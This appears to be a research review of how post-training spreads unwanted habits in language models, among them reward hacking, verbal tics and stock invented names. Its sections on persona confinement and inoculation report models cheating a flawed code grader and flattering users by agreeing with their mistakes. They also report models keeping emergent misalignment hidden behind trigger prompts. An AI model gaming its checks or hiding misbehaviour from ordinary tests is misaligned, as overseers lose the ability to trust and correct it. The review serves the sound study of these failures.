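The relaxed version had a larger advantage, but it used the labeller's preferences on all eight candidates for every prompt, while ordinary training used them only for the chosen answer. A developer who could afford eight times as many labels might do just as well by training the reward model on them.

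The lookahead result is more relevant to practice but weaker. Its win rate is 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, with the same random seed, so the test accounts for chance differences between questions but not between runs.

These comparisons don't show that ordinary training caused alignment collapse in Llama. They compare trained models with one another and not with the model before training, so ordinary training could still have improved Llama, but by less than FPO did. The labeller's preferences also depended on the probability the original Llama model assigned to each answer, so FPO may have done better on TruthfulQA partly because it kept the policy closer to that model.

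### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in almost every condition that could affect the outcome.

| Condition | Wolf and colleagues, most robust setup | Linear example | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels before the policy trains again | 1,000 pairs | One output | One pair per step |
| Reward model | 70 million parameters | 50 weights | Only the final layer trainable |
| Earlier labels | All kept | Not reused | Not reused |
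| Policy's next starting point | Original fine-tuned model | Latest output | Latest policy |

Gauthier and colleagues tested two of these conditions in a larger simulation, with outputs of ten numbers and a small neural network as the reward model. Over 4,000 rounds of ordinary training, the policy improved at first but then failed to reach the best output. When they widened the reward model's two layers from 32 units to 256, the collapse largely disappeared.

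Keeping all earlier outputs also brought the policy close to the best utility, whereas increasing the number of stored outputs from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent collapse. Each round added five outputs, so a store of 500 covered only the last 100 rounds. The full history grew to 20,000 outputs and included those from before the policy settled into a narrow region.

The study that warns of collapse also found that ordinary retraining can work with a capable reward model or a complete record. The more optimistic study found that a policy can fail to recover despite fresh labels if it continues from an overoptimised version of itself. These findings are compatible but not identical, since Wolf and colleagues link the failure they found to uniform answers, while the linear example fails because of which outputs receive labels. A policy that writes nearly the same answer every time would cause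 both problems.

The reward model must be able to express the distinction that the labels reveal, and this depends on more than its number of parameters. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the proxy was a hundred times smaller than the gold model but still improved. The linear reward model could not have represented a peak however many labels it received. In the Llama experiment, training could only change how the final layer weighted features that the rest of the reward model already calculated, which might be too restrictive if no feature separated a good answer from a superficially similar one.

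Earlier reward models were also more useful when the reward models were larger. At 70 million parameters, averaging their scores gave no clear advantage over using the latest model. When Wolf and colleagues increased the size to 160 million, using the mean or minimum score came close to the results from pooled data by the fourth round.

The range of answers labeled may matter more than how often new labels are collected. The linear example updates its reward model after every policy step, but every label covers the same narrow range. The AlpacaFarm experiment retrained much less often, on pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. This suggests that a developer trying to stop a tic could add answers from older models, or answers edited to remove the tic, to the comparisons. Neither study tested this approach on particular features.

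### Real raters and simulated ones

Fresh labels can correct a reward model's accidental errors only if they contain enough information about those errors. For a tic, the useful pairs are those in which only one answer has the tic. If the tic appears independently in a share p of answers, the share of useful pairs is 2p(1 − p). Out of 1,000 pairs, about 2 are useful when the tic appears in 0.1% of answers, 39 at 2%, 500 at 50%, and 39 again at 98%.

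Even 500 useful pairs are too few to measure a weak preference. At an uplift of 0.1, it takes about 1,600 useful pairs to distinguish the raters' 52.5% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence. With only 39, chance would typically shift the estimated uplift by about 0.3 in either direction, three times the uplift. A reward model can do better than this simple estimate by using information from similar words, but it can also fail to separate the word from the style around it.

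Retraining has an advantage because each new sample of labels brings new accidental errors. If these errors are independent and similar in size, their total after four rounds is typically about twice one round's error, compared with four times for a fixed reward model, which repeats the same error each round. But if the raters themselves slightly prefer the tic, that preference adds up every round, just as it would under a fixed reward. Measuring the raters' preferences more accurately would only make the reward model reproduce this one more faithfully.

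An experiment with a gold reward model cannot detect that problem, because the gold model's preferences count as correct by definition. If the gold model gives higher scores to long answers or a certain phrase, a policy that exploits this will appear to improve. The AlpacaFarm result therefore shows that a small reward model can catch up with a large one over several rounds, but it doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the large one about the final answers. Human raters could test this by comparing outputs from the first and fourth rounds.

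Real raters could also do better than the simulated ones, because people may tire of a phrase they see repeatedly, while the gold model scores each answer separately. But spreading the comparisons over thousands of raters, so that each sees only a few, would remove much of that advantage.

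## How a rewarded pattern spreads across prompts and personas

The compounding formula gives each prompt its own tic rate, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short stories, using only a reward model's score as the reward. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

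### "Galactic" stories and "Okay" replies

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been post-trained. The reward model was trained on people's choices between stories, and the prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Training used GRPO, as Zhong's runs did. In each of the 200 steps, the policy wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, which made about 100,000 stories over the whole run.

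Baldo and colleagues counted "galactic" in stories for 971 prompts that the policy had never trained on, so the policy had not just memorised the word for particular prompts. They don't explain why this word spread. In a parallel run, the policy kept raising the stakes of its plots to a planetary or cosmic scale, so the reward model may have given higher scores to stories with grand stakes, and "galactic" may just have come with them. As with the goblins, swapping the word and scoring both versions would help settle the question.

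A habit also spread in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts by name rose from 1% to 59%. Each story depends on the reasoning before it, so rewarding the story can strengthen habits in the reasoning too.

The second task was counselling. The policy read a conversation with a client and wrote the counsellor's next reply. The reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. When the policy was trained on this reward alone, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

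A judge model also checked the finished policy's replies for 20 habits, such as asking several questions at once or giving unprompted reassurance. Over 90% of the replies showed at least one habit, and the average reply showed more than four. That average had almost tripled during training, so it must have started at about one and a half. Since many replies would have shown a habit even without this training, the rise in "Okay" openers is clearer evidence that training spread a pattern.

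The habits came with a loss of quality. On MindEval, a benchmark in which a judge model rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, the policy's score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training, while its reward kept rising. The rating for natural, unformulaic language fell the most.

### Penalties written during training

The correction that Baldo and colleagues propose, *Dynalize*, looks for such habits while training is still running. It works as follows:

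1. Every five steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and whether each answer beat the average for its prompt.
2. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring answers and describes them so that a judge can check for them in a single answer. A flaw must appear under at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards flaws that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty is added each time.
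4. A smaller model checks every new answer against the active penalties, and each match lowers the answer's reward by 0.5.
5. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled answers trigger it any longer, and it can return later.

The policy therefore trains on

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

where r_RM is the ordinary reward-model score. By the Bradley–Terry rule, a penalty of 0.5 cancels an uplift that would make raters choose answers with the habit 62% of the time. If a habit's uplift is 0.3, the penalty turns it into a disadvantage of 0.2. If the uplift is 0.8, the habit still gains 0.3.

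| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling (1 to 6) | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories (0 to 100) | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Dynalize produced higher quality even at each run's best checkpoint, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have matched it. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. But two other judge models rated the same counselling conversations and found an advantage at least as large. The counselling comparison covers only one training run per method.

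Dynalize can act only on habits that are already visible. "Okay" openers spread just as quickly with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covered them. If a habit appears independently in 10% of answers, a sample of 32 has about an 84% chance of showing it under two or more prompts. The chance falls to about 4% for a habit in 1% of answers, and to about 1 in 2,000 at 0.1%, the starting rate in the earlier examples. A habit would therefore usually have to become fairly common before Dynalize could respond. After it did, the most common habits stayed at low rates until the end of training.

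Most of the added computation comes from the judge, which has to read every answer the policy produces. Correcting the reward model once, using the habits Dynalize had found, might take less. Baldo and colleagues tried this by adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. The new reward model was no more accurate on test data (78.6% against 78.5%), and a policy trained on it again improved at first, then got worse.

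They describe the habits in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, but the two lists overlap a lot. Both contain "Stacked multi-part questions", and both penalise restating the client's words before a question and explaining clinical reasons at length. So the retraining seems to have failed partly on habits it was meant to remove. The preferred answers also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, which may have helped its other biases survive.

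Longer conversations did not solve the problem either. Without Dynalize, quality still rose and then fell when the policy wrote up to four replies in a row, even though the reward model was given the earlier replies and might have penalized the repetition.

### One set of parameters for every prompt

A training step that makes "galactic" more likely in a story about dragons changes parameters that the model also uses when writing a story about divorce. The step can make the word more or less likely in the divorce story, depending on how the model uses those parameters in each story.

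*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured this effect in a model with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model solved 64 single-digit multiplications, such as 7 × 8. An automatic checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each problem. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others several problems or all 64 shared the same one. The checker had the same number of errors in each case.

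The exact formula for the best policy predicts no change in the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because answers with equal reward keep the same relative odds. Before reinforcement learning, that share was 12.8%. The table shows how many percentage points training added or removed, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Each accepted wrong answer works on one problem | One wrong answer works on all 64 |
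|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, smaller steps | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients, steps three times as large | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10.3 | +66.3 |

Sharing parameters across problems reduced errors that worked on only one problem but could greatly amplify an error that worked on all of them. To check that sharing was responsible, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each problem. The number of problems on which an error worked then made almost no difference. Even when the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the separate copies finished with 95.9% accuracy.

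A simplified calculation explains why the effect can go either way. Suppose the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on a share u of problems, the model gives that answer equally often on all of them, and a share V of all its answers currently pass. Training strengthens an answer in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. The push is 1 − V on problems where the wrong answer passes and −V on the rest, so the average push is

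$$u(1-V) + (1-u)(-V) = u - V$$

If answers containing the error pass on 70% of problems and the model's overall pass rate is 50%, training makes the error more common. The error becomes less common once the overall pass rate reaches 90%. Li and colleagues found other effects of about the same size, so the formula is only a rough guide to the direction of change. Very large training steps could amplify even an error that worked on a single problem.

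How an error spreads also depends on where the model already makes it. In the main experiment, when a wrong answer passed on a quarter of the problems, those problems accounted for about 68% of the model's total probability of giving it. Training on the other three quarters discouraged the answer only weakly, because the model seldom gave it there.

The same reasoning applies to a tic with a graded reward. Suppose half of all prompts ask for stories and half ask about tax. Goblins appear in 10% of the story answers, where they raise the reward by 0.5, and in 0.1% of the tax answers, where they lower it by 0.2. For each kind of prompt, the push is the covariance between goblins and reward, p(1 − p)δ, where p is the goblin rate and δ is the change in reward when goblins appear. This is +0.045 for stories and −0.0002 for tax. If the model uses mostly the same parameters for both kinds of prompt,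 training on stories can raise the goblin rate in tax answers even though goblins lower the reward there. The opposing push grows only as goblins become more common in tax answers.

The breadth of a faulty reward therefore matters as well as its size. In one test, Li and colleagues removed either an error that worked on every problem or the same number of errors that each worked on only one problem. Removing the shared error left accuracy 8 points higher with the smaller steps and 38 points higher with the larger ones. The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in most of the datasets OpenAI audited, which suggests its bias was broad.

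The multiplication model is very different from a chatbot. Its errors were single two-digit answers that the researchers had planted in earlier training, and nobody has yet made the same measurement on a large language model. It is also unknown whether "galactic" earned extra reward on most prompts or only a few.

### From one system prompt to the default assistant

The system prompt used in training can also limit how far a habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues trained small models to mention goblins under different system prompts, the habit spread widely from some prompts and hardly at all from others. They explain this with the Persona Hierarchy Model, in which a chatbot's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when given no role, also influences its behaviour in other roles. Training under a prompt that leaves the model close to its default would change that persona and so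 affect every role, while training under a more unusual prompt would mostly change the role set by that prompt.

To test this, they first measured how far each system prompt moved the model from its default before any fine-tuning. They fed the model 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last input token, and calculated the distance between that average and the one without a system prompt. They then trained 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, agreeing with users' mistakes, reasoning at shorter length, and writing code that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones.

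Habits stayed more confined when the prompt was further from the default. The average correlation between distance and confinement was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance can therefore help rank prompts by risk, but it can't predict how common a habit will become elsewhere.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the distance directly. They trained Qwen to answer ordinary web text under the playful mentor prompt (the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt) as it would without a system prompt. This removed 94% of the distance. They then trained each habit under the playful prompt and measured how much more common it was under that prompt than under others.

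| Habit | Gap without the extra training (points) | Gap after it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users' mistakes | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Code that passes only visible tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |
| Goblin mentions | 61.9 | 51.3 |

The two other habits spread almost completely, as the theory predicts, but the goblin habit mostly stayed under the playful prompt, so distance from the default isn't the only thing that matters. Extra training of any kind may also explain part of the change for agreement, since training on two unrelated personas narrowed that gap to 16.9 points while barely changing the distance.

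Widespread and confined habits also depended on different parts of the input. Every conversation contains the same short markers just before the assistant's answer, whatever the system prompt. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trained model's activations at those markers with the original model's, the widespread habits became weaker. Confined habits depended more on the activations at the system prompt. This fits the idea of a shared persona, but it could also mean that the model ties a habit to whichever part of the input best predicts it.

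### Keeping a habit inside its training prompt

If habits spread by changing the default persona, a developer could try to keep that persona from changing. In Zhao and colleagues' method, *persona-preserving regularisation*, the model learns the habit under one system prompt, while a KL penalty keeps its answers without a system prompt close to those of the original model. A simpler version mixes the original model's ordinary answers into the training data.

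The penalty worked well in supervised fine-tuning. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", it cut Qwen's average goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. But an average over other prompts can hide a high rate under one that closely resembles the training prompt. The penalty also can't remove a habit the original model already has, and neither can restarting each round from that model.

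The result was different in reinforcement learning, where Qwen solved coding problems under a flawed grader that accepted any program that defined its own test to pass. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt, even when the prompt forbade cheating. With the new penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% under every prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A conventional KL penalty also stopped the cheating but left accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

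The new penalty prevented cheating even under the training prompt, rather than confining it to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen. Prevention is better than confinement for an unwanted quirk, but the same penalty might stop a developer from training a distinctive style into a single persona.

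Diluting the training data can confine a behaviour to certain prompts while appearing to remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which models trained on narrow harmful data become harmful on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. Reducing the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered that rate only to 22.3%.

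In the earlier dilution calculation, adding human text lowers a tic's rate everywhere. These results suggest that a model can learn when to use the tic if something in the prompt separates the two kinds of data. A developer who diluted goblin-filled stories with plain business writing might find no goblins in an ordinary test, even though the model still put plenty of them in stories.

### Inoculation prompting

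*Inoculation prompting* ties an unwanted behaviour to a prompt that the developer will later remove. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to answer in another language, but the example answers are also entirely in capitals. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the instruction "You always capitalize your responses" to every example. The instruction already makes capitals likely, so the model has less to learn about them, but it still has to learn the language. One hypothesis is that the model comes to associate capitals with the instruction and will write in normal case once the developer removes it.

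Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues tested how well behavior trained under one system prompt stays confined to that prompt (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on five sets of harmful advice, each time with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without a system prompt, the resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average. With the training prompt restored, the rate rose to 48.1%.

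An instruction to be evil could make even an ordinary model misbehave, so misbehavior after an innocent prompt is better evidence of a hidden association. Prompts that asked for unusual tips also raised the rate. Tan and colleagues, who helped introduce the method in 2025, had already found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated with the evil-assistant prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, could trigger it if they were similar in form to the prompt used in training. The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

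This makes it hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will bring the habit back. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activations under each test prompt with its activations during inoculated training. For the habit of writing in capitals, this similarity had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with how often the habit returned. Similarity in the prompts' wording had a slightly negative correlation, perhaps because an instruction not to use capitals is worded much like an instruction to use them. If the same is true of other tics, a model inoculated with "always mention goblins" would also need testing under "never mention goblins".

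Using an invented word in the training prompt does not seem to solve this. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about a made-up "quarantine" token, which marked a setting where AI systems may misbehave, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that token in the system prompt. Without the token, the fine-tuned model gave risky advice 21% of the time. This rose to 38% when the model was told it was in "sandbox mode", and to 51% when it was told it was in "quarantine mode", in ordinary words instead of the token. None of these prompts had produced risky advice before the fine-tuning, so the model was not simply obeying them.

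Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better than the invented token in this experiment. It was much less reliable in the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where models trained with an instruction to cheat still cheated in 23% to 45% of answers when the instruction was removed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) presents a possible fix, a further round of training in which the model learns to answer with the inoculation prompt restored as it would without one.

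Inoculation also depends on knowing which traits to inoculate against. Some of the risky advice that O'Brien and colleagues used was in German or Shakespearean English. Their inoculation prompts described only the harmful advice, and the styles still spread to ordinary answers. The researchers wanted this, but an unnoticed tic in the training data could spread the same way.

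## Overused words and stock names across models

Some verbal habits appear in models from several companies, so a fault in one company's reward, like the one behind the goblins, can't explain them. The models may have learned them from similar text, from raters with similar tastes, or from one another's output. Many people suspect that the raters are the cause, and researchers have tested this mainly on the vocabulary of scientific writing.

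### Finding the overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They ranked words by how much more common they were in 2024 than in 2020. They then worked down the list, skipping words whose increase had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words whose increase they couldn't explain.

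A word's use can rise suddenly for reasons other than chatbots, so Juzek and Ward checked by having GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had risen the most in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words, while "intricate" had risen from 6.2 to 44.2.

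The training text seemed an unlikely source, since these words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and preprint abstracts than in GPT-3.5's writing. Another theory was that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that raters from Nigeria had passed it on. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English. But most of its samples contain only about a million words each, so a word as rare as "delve" could be missing from one by chance.

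They also compared Llama 2 before post-training (the *base* model) with its chat version. GPT-3.5's abstracts were slightly less predictable than the human ones for the base model, but clearly more predictable for the chat version. Post-training had therefore moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing. The comparison covered whole texts, so it can't show that the 21 words were responsible.

### A slight preference among raters

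If raters caused the overuse, people should prefer text that contains these words. In Juzek and Ward's first test, 201 participants in India chose between abstracts with and without them, and showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without it. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. The abstracts were also flawed, because GPT-3.5 had been instructed to use words like "surpasses" even where they didn't fit the content.

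Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, fixed both problems. They first had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts to see which words post-training had made more common. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The relative increase is larger for "nuanced", but the base model used that word only once or twice. Of the 814 words that became significantly more common, 813 were also more common in the post-trained model's text than in the human-written endings, so post-training moved the vocabulary away from human usage.

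Next, the post-trained model wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. Juzek and Ward scored each abstract by how heavily it used the words that post-training had promoted. They then paired high-scoring with low-scoring abstracts of similar length on the same topic, leaving out any that contained "delve" or other notorious AI words. The 400 participants came from African and Southeast Asian countries where English is widely used, because companies often recruit raters in the Global South. After removing careless responses, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants chose the abstract with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time.

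By the Bradley–Terry rule, that is an uplift of 0.096, almost the same as the 0.1 in the earlier goblin example. With β at 0.1 and a reset each round, it would multiply a rare word's odds by 2.6 per round. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would take three or four such rounds. The real process probably took more rounds or used a weaker penalty, because the 0.096 is for the whole difference between two abstracts, and any single word probably accounted for only part of it.

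So a preference too slight for a rater to notice could be strong enough to produce the overuse, though it is less certain that it did. The paired abstracts differed in more than the promoted words, a problem shared by OpenAI's goblin audit. With only 30 pairs, a few in which the high-scoring abstract was simply better written could account for a split of 52.4% to 47.6%. No one trained a model on these ratings to see whether its vocabulary changed. Juzek and Ward also doubt that Llama's or ChatGPT's raters saw many scientific abstracts. They think it more likely that raters judged academic writing in general and that their preferences carried over to abstracts.

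### Two measures of overuse

Juzek and Ward chose their first list partly by hand, which makes the method hard to repeat in other fields or languages. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) replaced this step with two scores. They had base and post-trained versions of six open model families continue the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021. They then recorded whether a given word appeared in a 50-word stretch of each continuation and of the human ending.

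Let H, B and I be the shares of human, base-model and post-trained stretches that contain the word. (A small correction keeps any share from being exactly zero.) The *Lexical Alignment Score* (LAS) of a post-trained model is

$$\mathrm{LAS} = I - H$$

A base model's score is B − H. The *Triangulated Preference Shift* (TPS) estimates how much of the overuse appeared after the base stage:

$$\mathrm{TPS} = \min(I-H,\; I-B) - \max(0,\; B-H)$$

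Take the word "suggest". Averaged over the six post-trained models, its LAS is 0.093, so it appears in about nine more stretches per hundred than in human writing. That might look like an effect of preference training, but the base models average 0.096. With these averages, I − B is −0.003, and

$$\mathrm{TPS} = \min(0.093,\,-0.003) - 0.096 = -0.099$$

"Furthermore" has an LAS of 0.077 and a TPS of 0.075. The scores can be this close only if the base models hardly overused the word, so post-training accounts for nearly all of its overuse. Post-training accounts for none of the overuse of "suggest".

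The TPS is conservative and doesn't give a word's exact gain from post-training. If a word appears in 10% of human stretches of text, 12% of base-model stretches and 20% of post-trained ones, post-training added eight points, but the TPS is 0.06 because it subtracts the base model's two-point excess over human text twice. The word "preference" in the score's name is also too specific, because developers apply both supervised fine-tuning and preference training between the base and post-trained versions, and the score can't separate their effects. A third measurement, taken between those two stages, could separate them.

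Both scores use percentage points, so they are most sensitive to common words. The highest-scoring items include "to" and "these". If "goblins" rose from 0.01% of stretches to 0.1%, the LAS would increase by only 0.0009, even though the word would be ten times as common. Juzek and colleagues suggest ratios for such cases, and log-odds would also work.

In five of the six families, the post-trained model was closer to human usage overall than the base model. For nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs alone, the result reversed in four families. Post-training seems to improve the balance of ordinary grammatical words while making the more noticeable vocabulary less human. The effect may be larger or smaller in everyday use, because the models in this test always chose the most likely next word, which can make a slightly favored word appear constantly.

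### Training objectives and scale

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that post-training does not worsen stylistic distortion. It also claims that training objectives matter more than model size.

Most chatbot prompts call for an explanation, and explanations contain more headings and lists than text in general. Even a model that had learned its training text perfectly would therefore use more headings than that text does. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between chatbot answers and a broad sample of human writing. Juzek and colleagues largely avoided the problem by comparing human and chatbot endings of the same abstracts.

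Mahapatra counted 24 features, from semicolons to "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models. He divided each feature's rate by its rate in a collection of human text to get an amplification ratio, so a ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the human text does. To test the effect of post-training, he compared the average ratio in four pairs of models.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version | p-value |
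|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but Mahapatra concludes from the p-values that post-training makes no difference. The p-values are high because a few features dominate the averages, and with such uneven data a large real effect could easily fail the test. Headings alone account for more than four fifths of the post-trained OLMo's figure. Mahapatra's result doesn't contradict Juzek and colleagues, who measured each word separately on tens of thousands of passages.

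The evidence on model size is also weak. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and distortion was 0.21, which was not significant. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

To test the training objective, Mahapatra trained four models of 410 million parameters from scratch, three of them with a bonus for spreading probability over more possible next words. The weak bonus came closest to human rates, with an average amplification ratio of 0.96, compared with 0.63 for no bonus, 2.16 for the medium bonus and 0.78 for the strong one. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, only from 48 to 54. Mahapatra recommends the strong bonus, mainly for its more varied wording, but that bonus raised perplexity to 787.

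These runs suggest that changing the objective can alter a model's stylistic habits. All four models were the same size, so the runs can't show that the objective matters more than scale. They also changed the pretraining objective, so they don't measure how much preference training contributes.

One of Mahapatra's measurements doesn't fit well with the view that raters created these habits. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B overused "delve into" the most, at 178 times the human rate, even though no rater had shaped it directly. It may have learned the phrase from chatbot text on the web, or the prompts may have called for the kind of essay in which the phrase is common.

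### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Invented names are good markers of habit because a request for a fictional scientist rarely requires a particular name. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT with 30 prompts for a single fictional expert and 30 for a pair. Each model family had its own recurring names. The table gives the highest rate found in any version.

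| Family | Favourite name | Share of single-expert answers | Usual partner | Share of pair answers with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | – |

Brzozowski and Chung say the couples appear together far more often than chance. This is doubtful for Claude Sonnet 4, the version of Claude with the highest rate. Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of its pair answers and Marcus Chen in 30%, so they would appear together 18% of the time if the names were chosen independently, compared with the 23% observed. The claim is better supported for Claude Opus 4, where the observed rate was 20% and the expected rate about 10%.

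Newer versions of Claude use the name Elena Vasquez less. It appeared in 20 of 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and in 2 of 30 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The decline was uneven. With 30 prompts, one answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points, but a fall from 20 to 2 is too large to be chance. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to active suppression at each release. The counts aren't enough to establish that, because new training data could have displaced the name without anyone trying to remove it.

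The study didn't include base models, so it is unclear how much preference training contributed to any of these names. Brzozowski and Chung cite Guillaume Laforge, who traced "Dr. Thorne" to science-fiction book descriptions in public datasets. That could explain where Gemini got the name, but it could hardly explain why Gemini used Aris Thorne 93% of the time. Some later stage of training may have made a leading candidate nearly certain, as happens when a model is rewarded for its own most probable answers.

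The names have also spread to places where readers may take them for real people. A Spanish-language website about volcanoes presents Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as its expert team. A clinic's website lists Elena Vasquez among its staff, beside a stock photograph. On Amazon, one pen name has 88 books, with Vasquez and Chen as recurring protagonists, and Elara Voss appears in more than 62. Web searches for Vasquez and Chen found 460 pages with both names in the title or description, but this count is weak evidence of how common the names are, since the searches looked for them.

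On Zenodo, a research repository that CERN runs, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers that claimed to come from two nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. They searched by journal title, not by her name, but they had originally found the titles in papers with these stock authors, so the search wasn't fully independent.

### From the web back into training

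Text like this could now enter the training data of later models. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The earlier dilution calculation assumed that a tic keeps its original rate in human text, which limits how common it can become. But in PubMed, the rate of "delves" was 68 times as high in 2024 as in 2020.

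The public-text route remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies shows that such text has raised the rate of a word or name in a later model. Juzek and Ward mention the possibility only as a concern, and Brzozowski and Chung traced the names onto the web but did not test whether they returned in later models.

There is more direct evidence that names spread through fine-tuning. Before the study of stock names, Brzozowski and other colleagues examined models that developers had fine-tuned on synthetic text from Claude Sonnet. "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", a name Claude used to produce often, kept appearing in these models' output across five unrelated subjects. Training on Claude's examples was enough to pass on the name, without any reward for using it.

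There is only weak, conflicting evidence on whether models pick up these habits from web text. A base model used "delve into" at a high rate, as one would expect if its pretraining data included chatbot text. But Claude's use of the name Elena Vasquez fell while the number of web pages containing it grew, though Anthropic could have filtered out those pages or trained Claude to avoid the name.

The name Elara Voss could help show where models get their stock names, because Brzozowski and Chung report that it did not appear before language models. If other companies' base models started producing it only once their training text included recent web pages, those pages would be the likely source. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with the pages that contain the name and one without them.

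### Models in autumn 2026

Companies have since replaced most of the models behind these figures. Wu and colleagues reviewed the current models of eight developers as of 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of their verbal habits. They collected no new outputs themselves. (An earlier version of the review had a "Verbal Tic Index", but the October version contains no such ranking.)

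User accounts of recent models' prose are mixed. One user found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models, and another complained of coined expressions and convoluted sentences in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Several people found Claude Opus 5.5 clearer than its predecessor. Few of these accounts include full prompts and outputs, and none includes a rate that could be compared between models.

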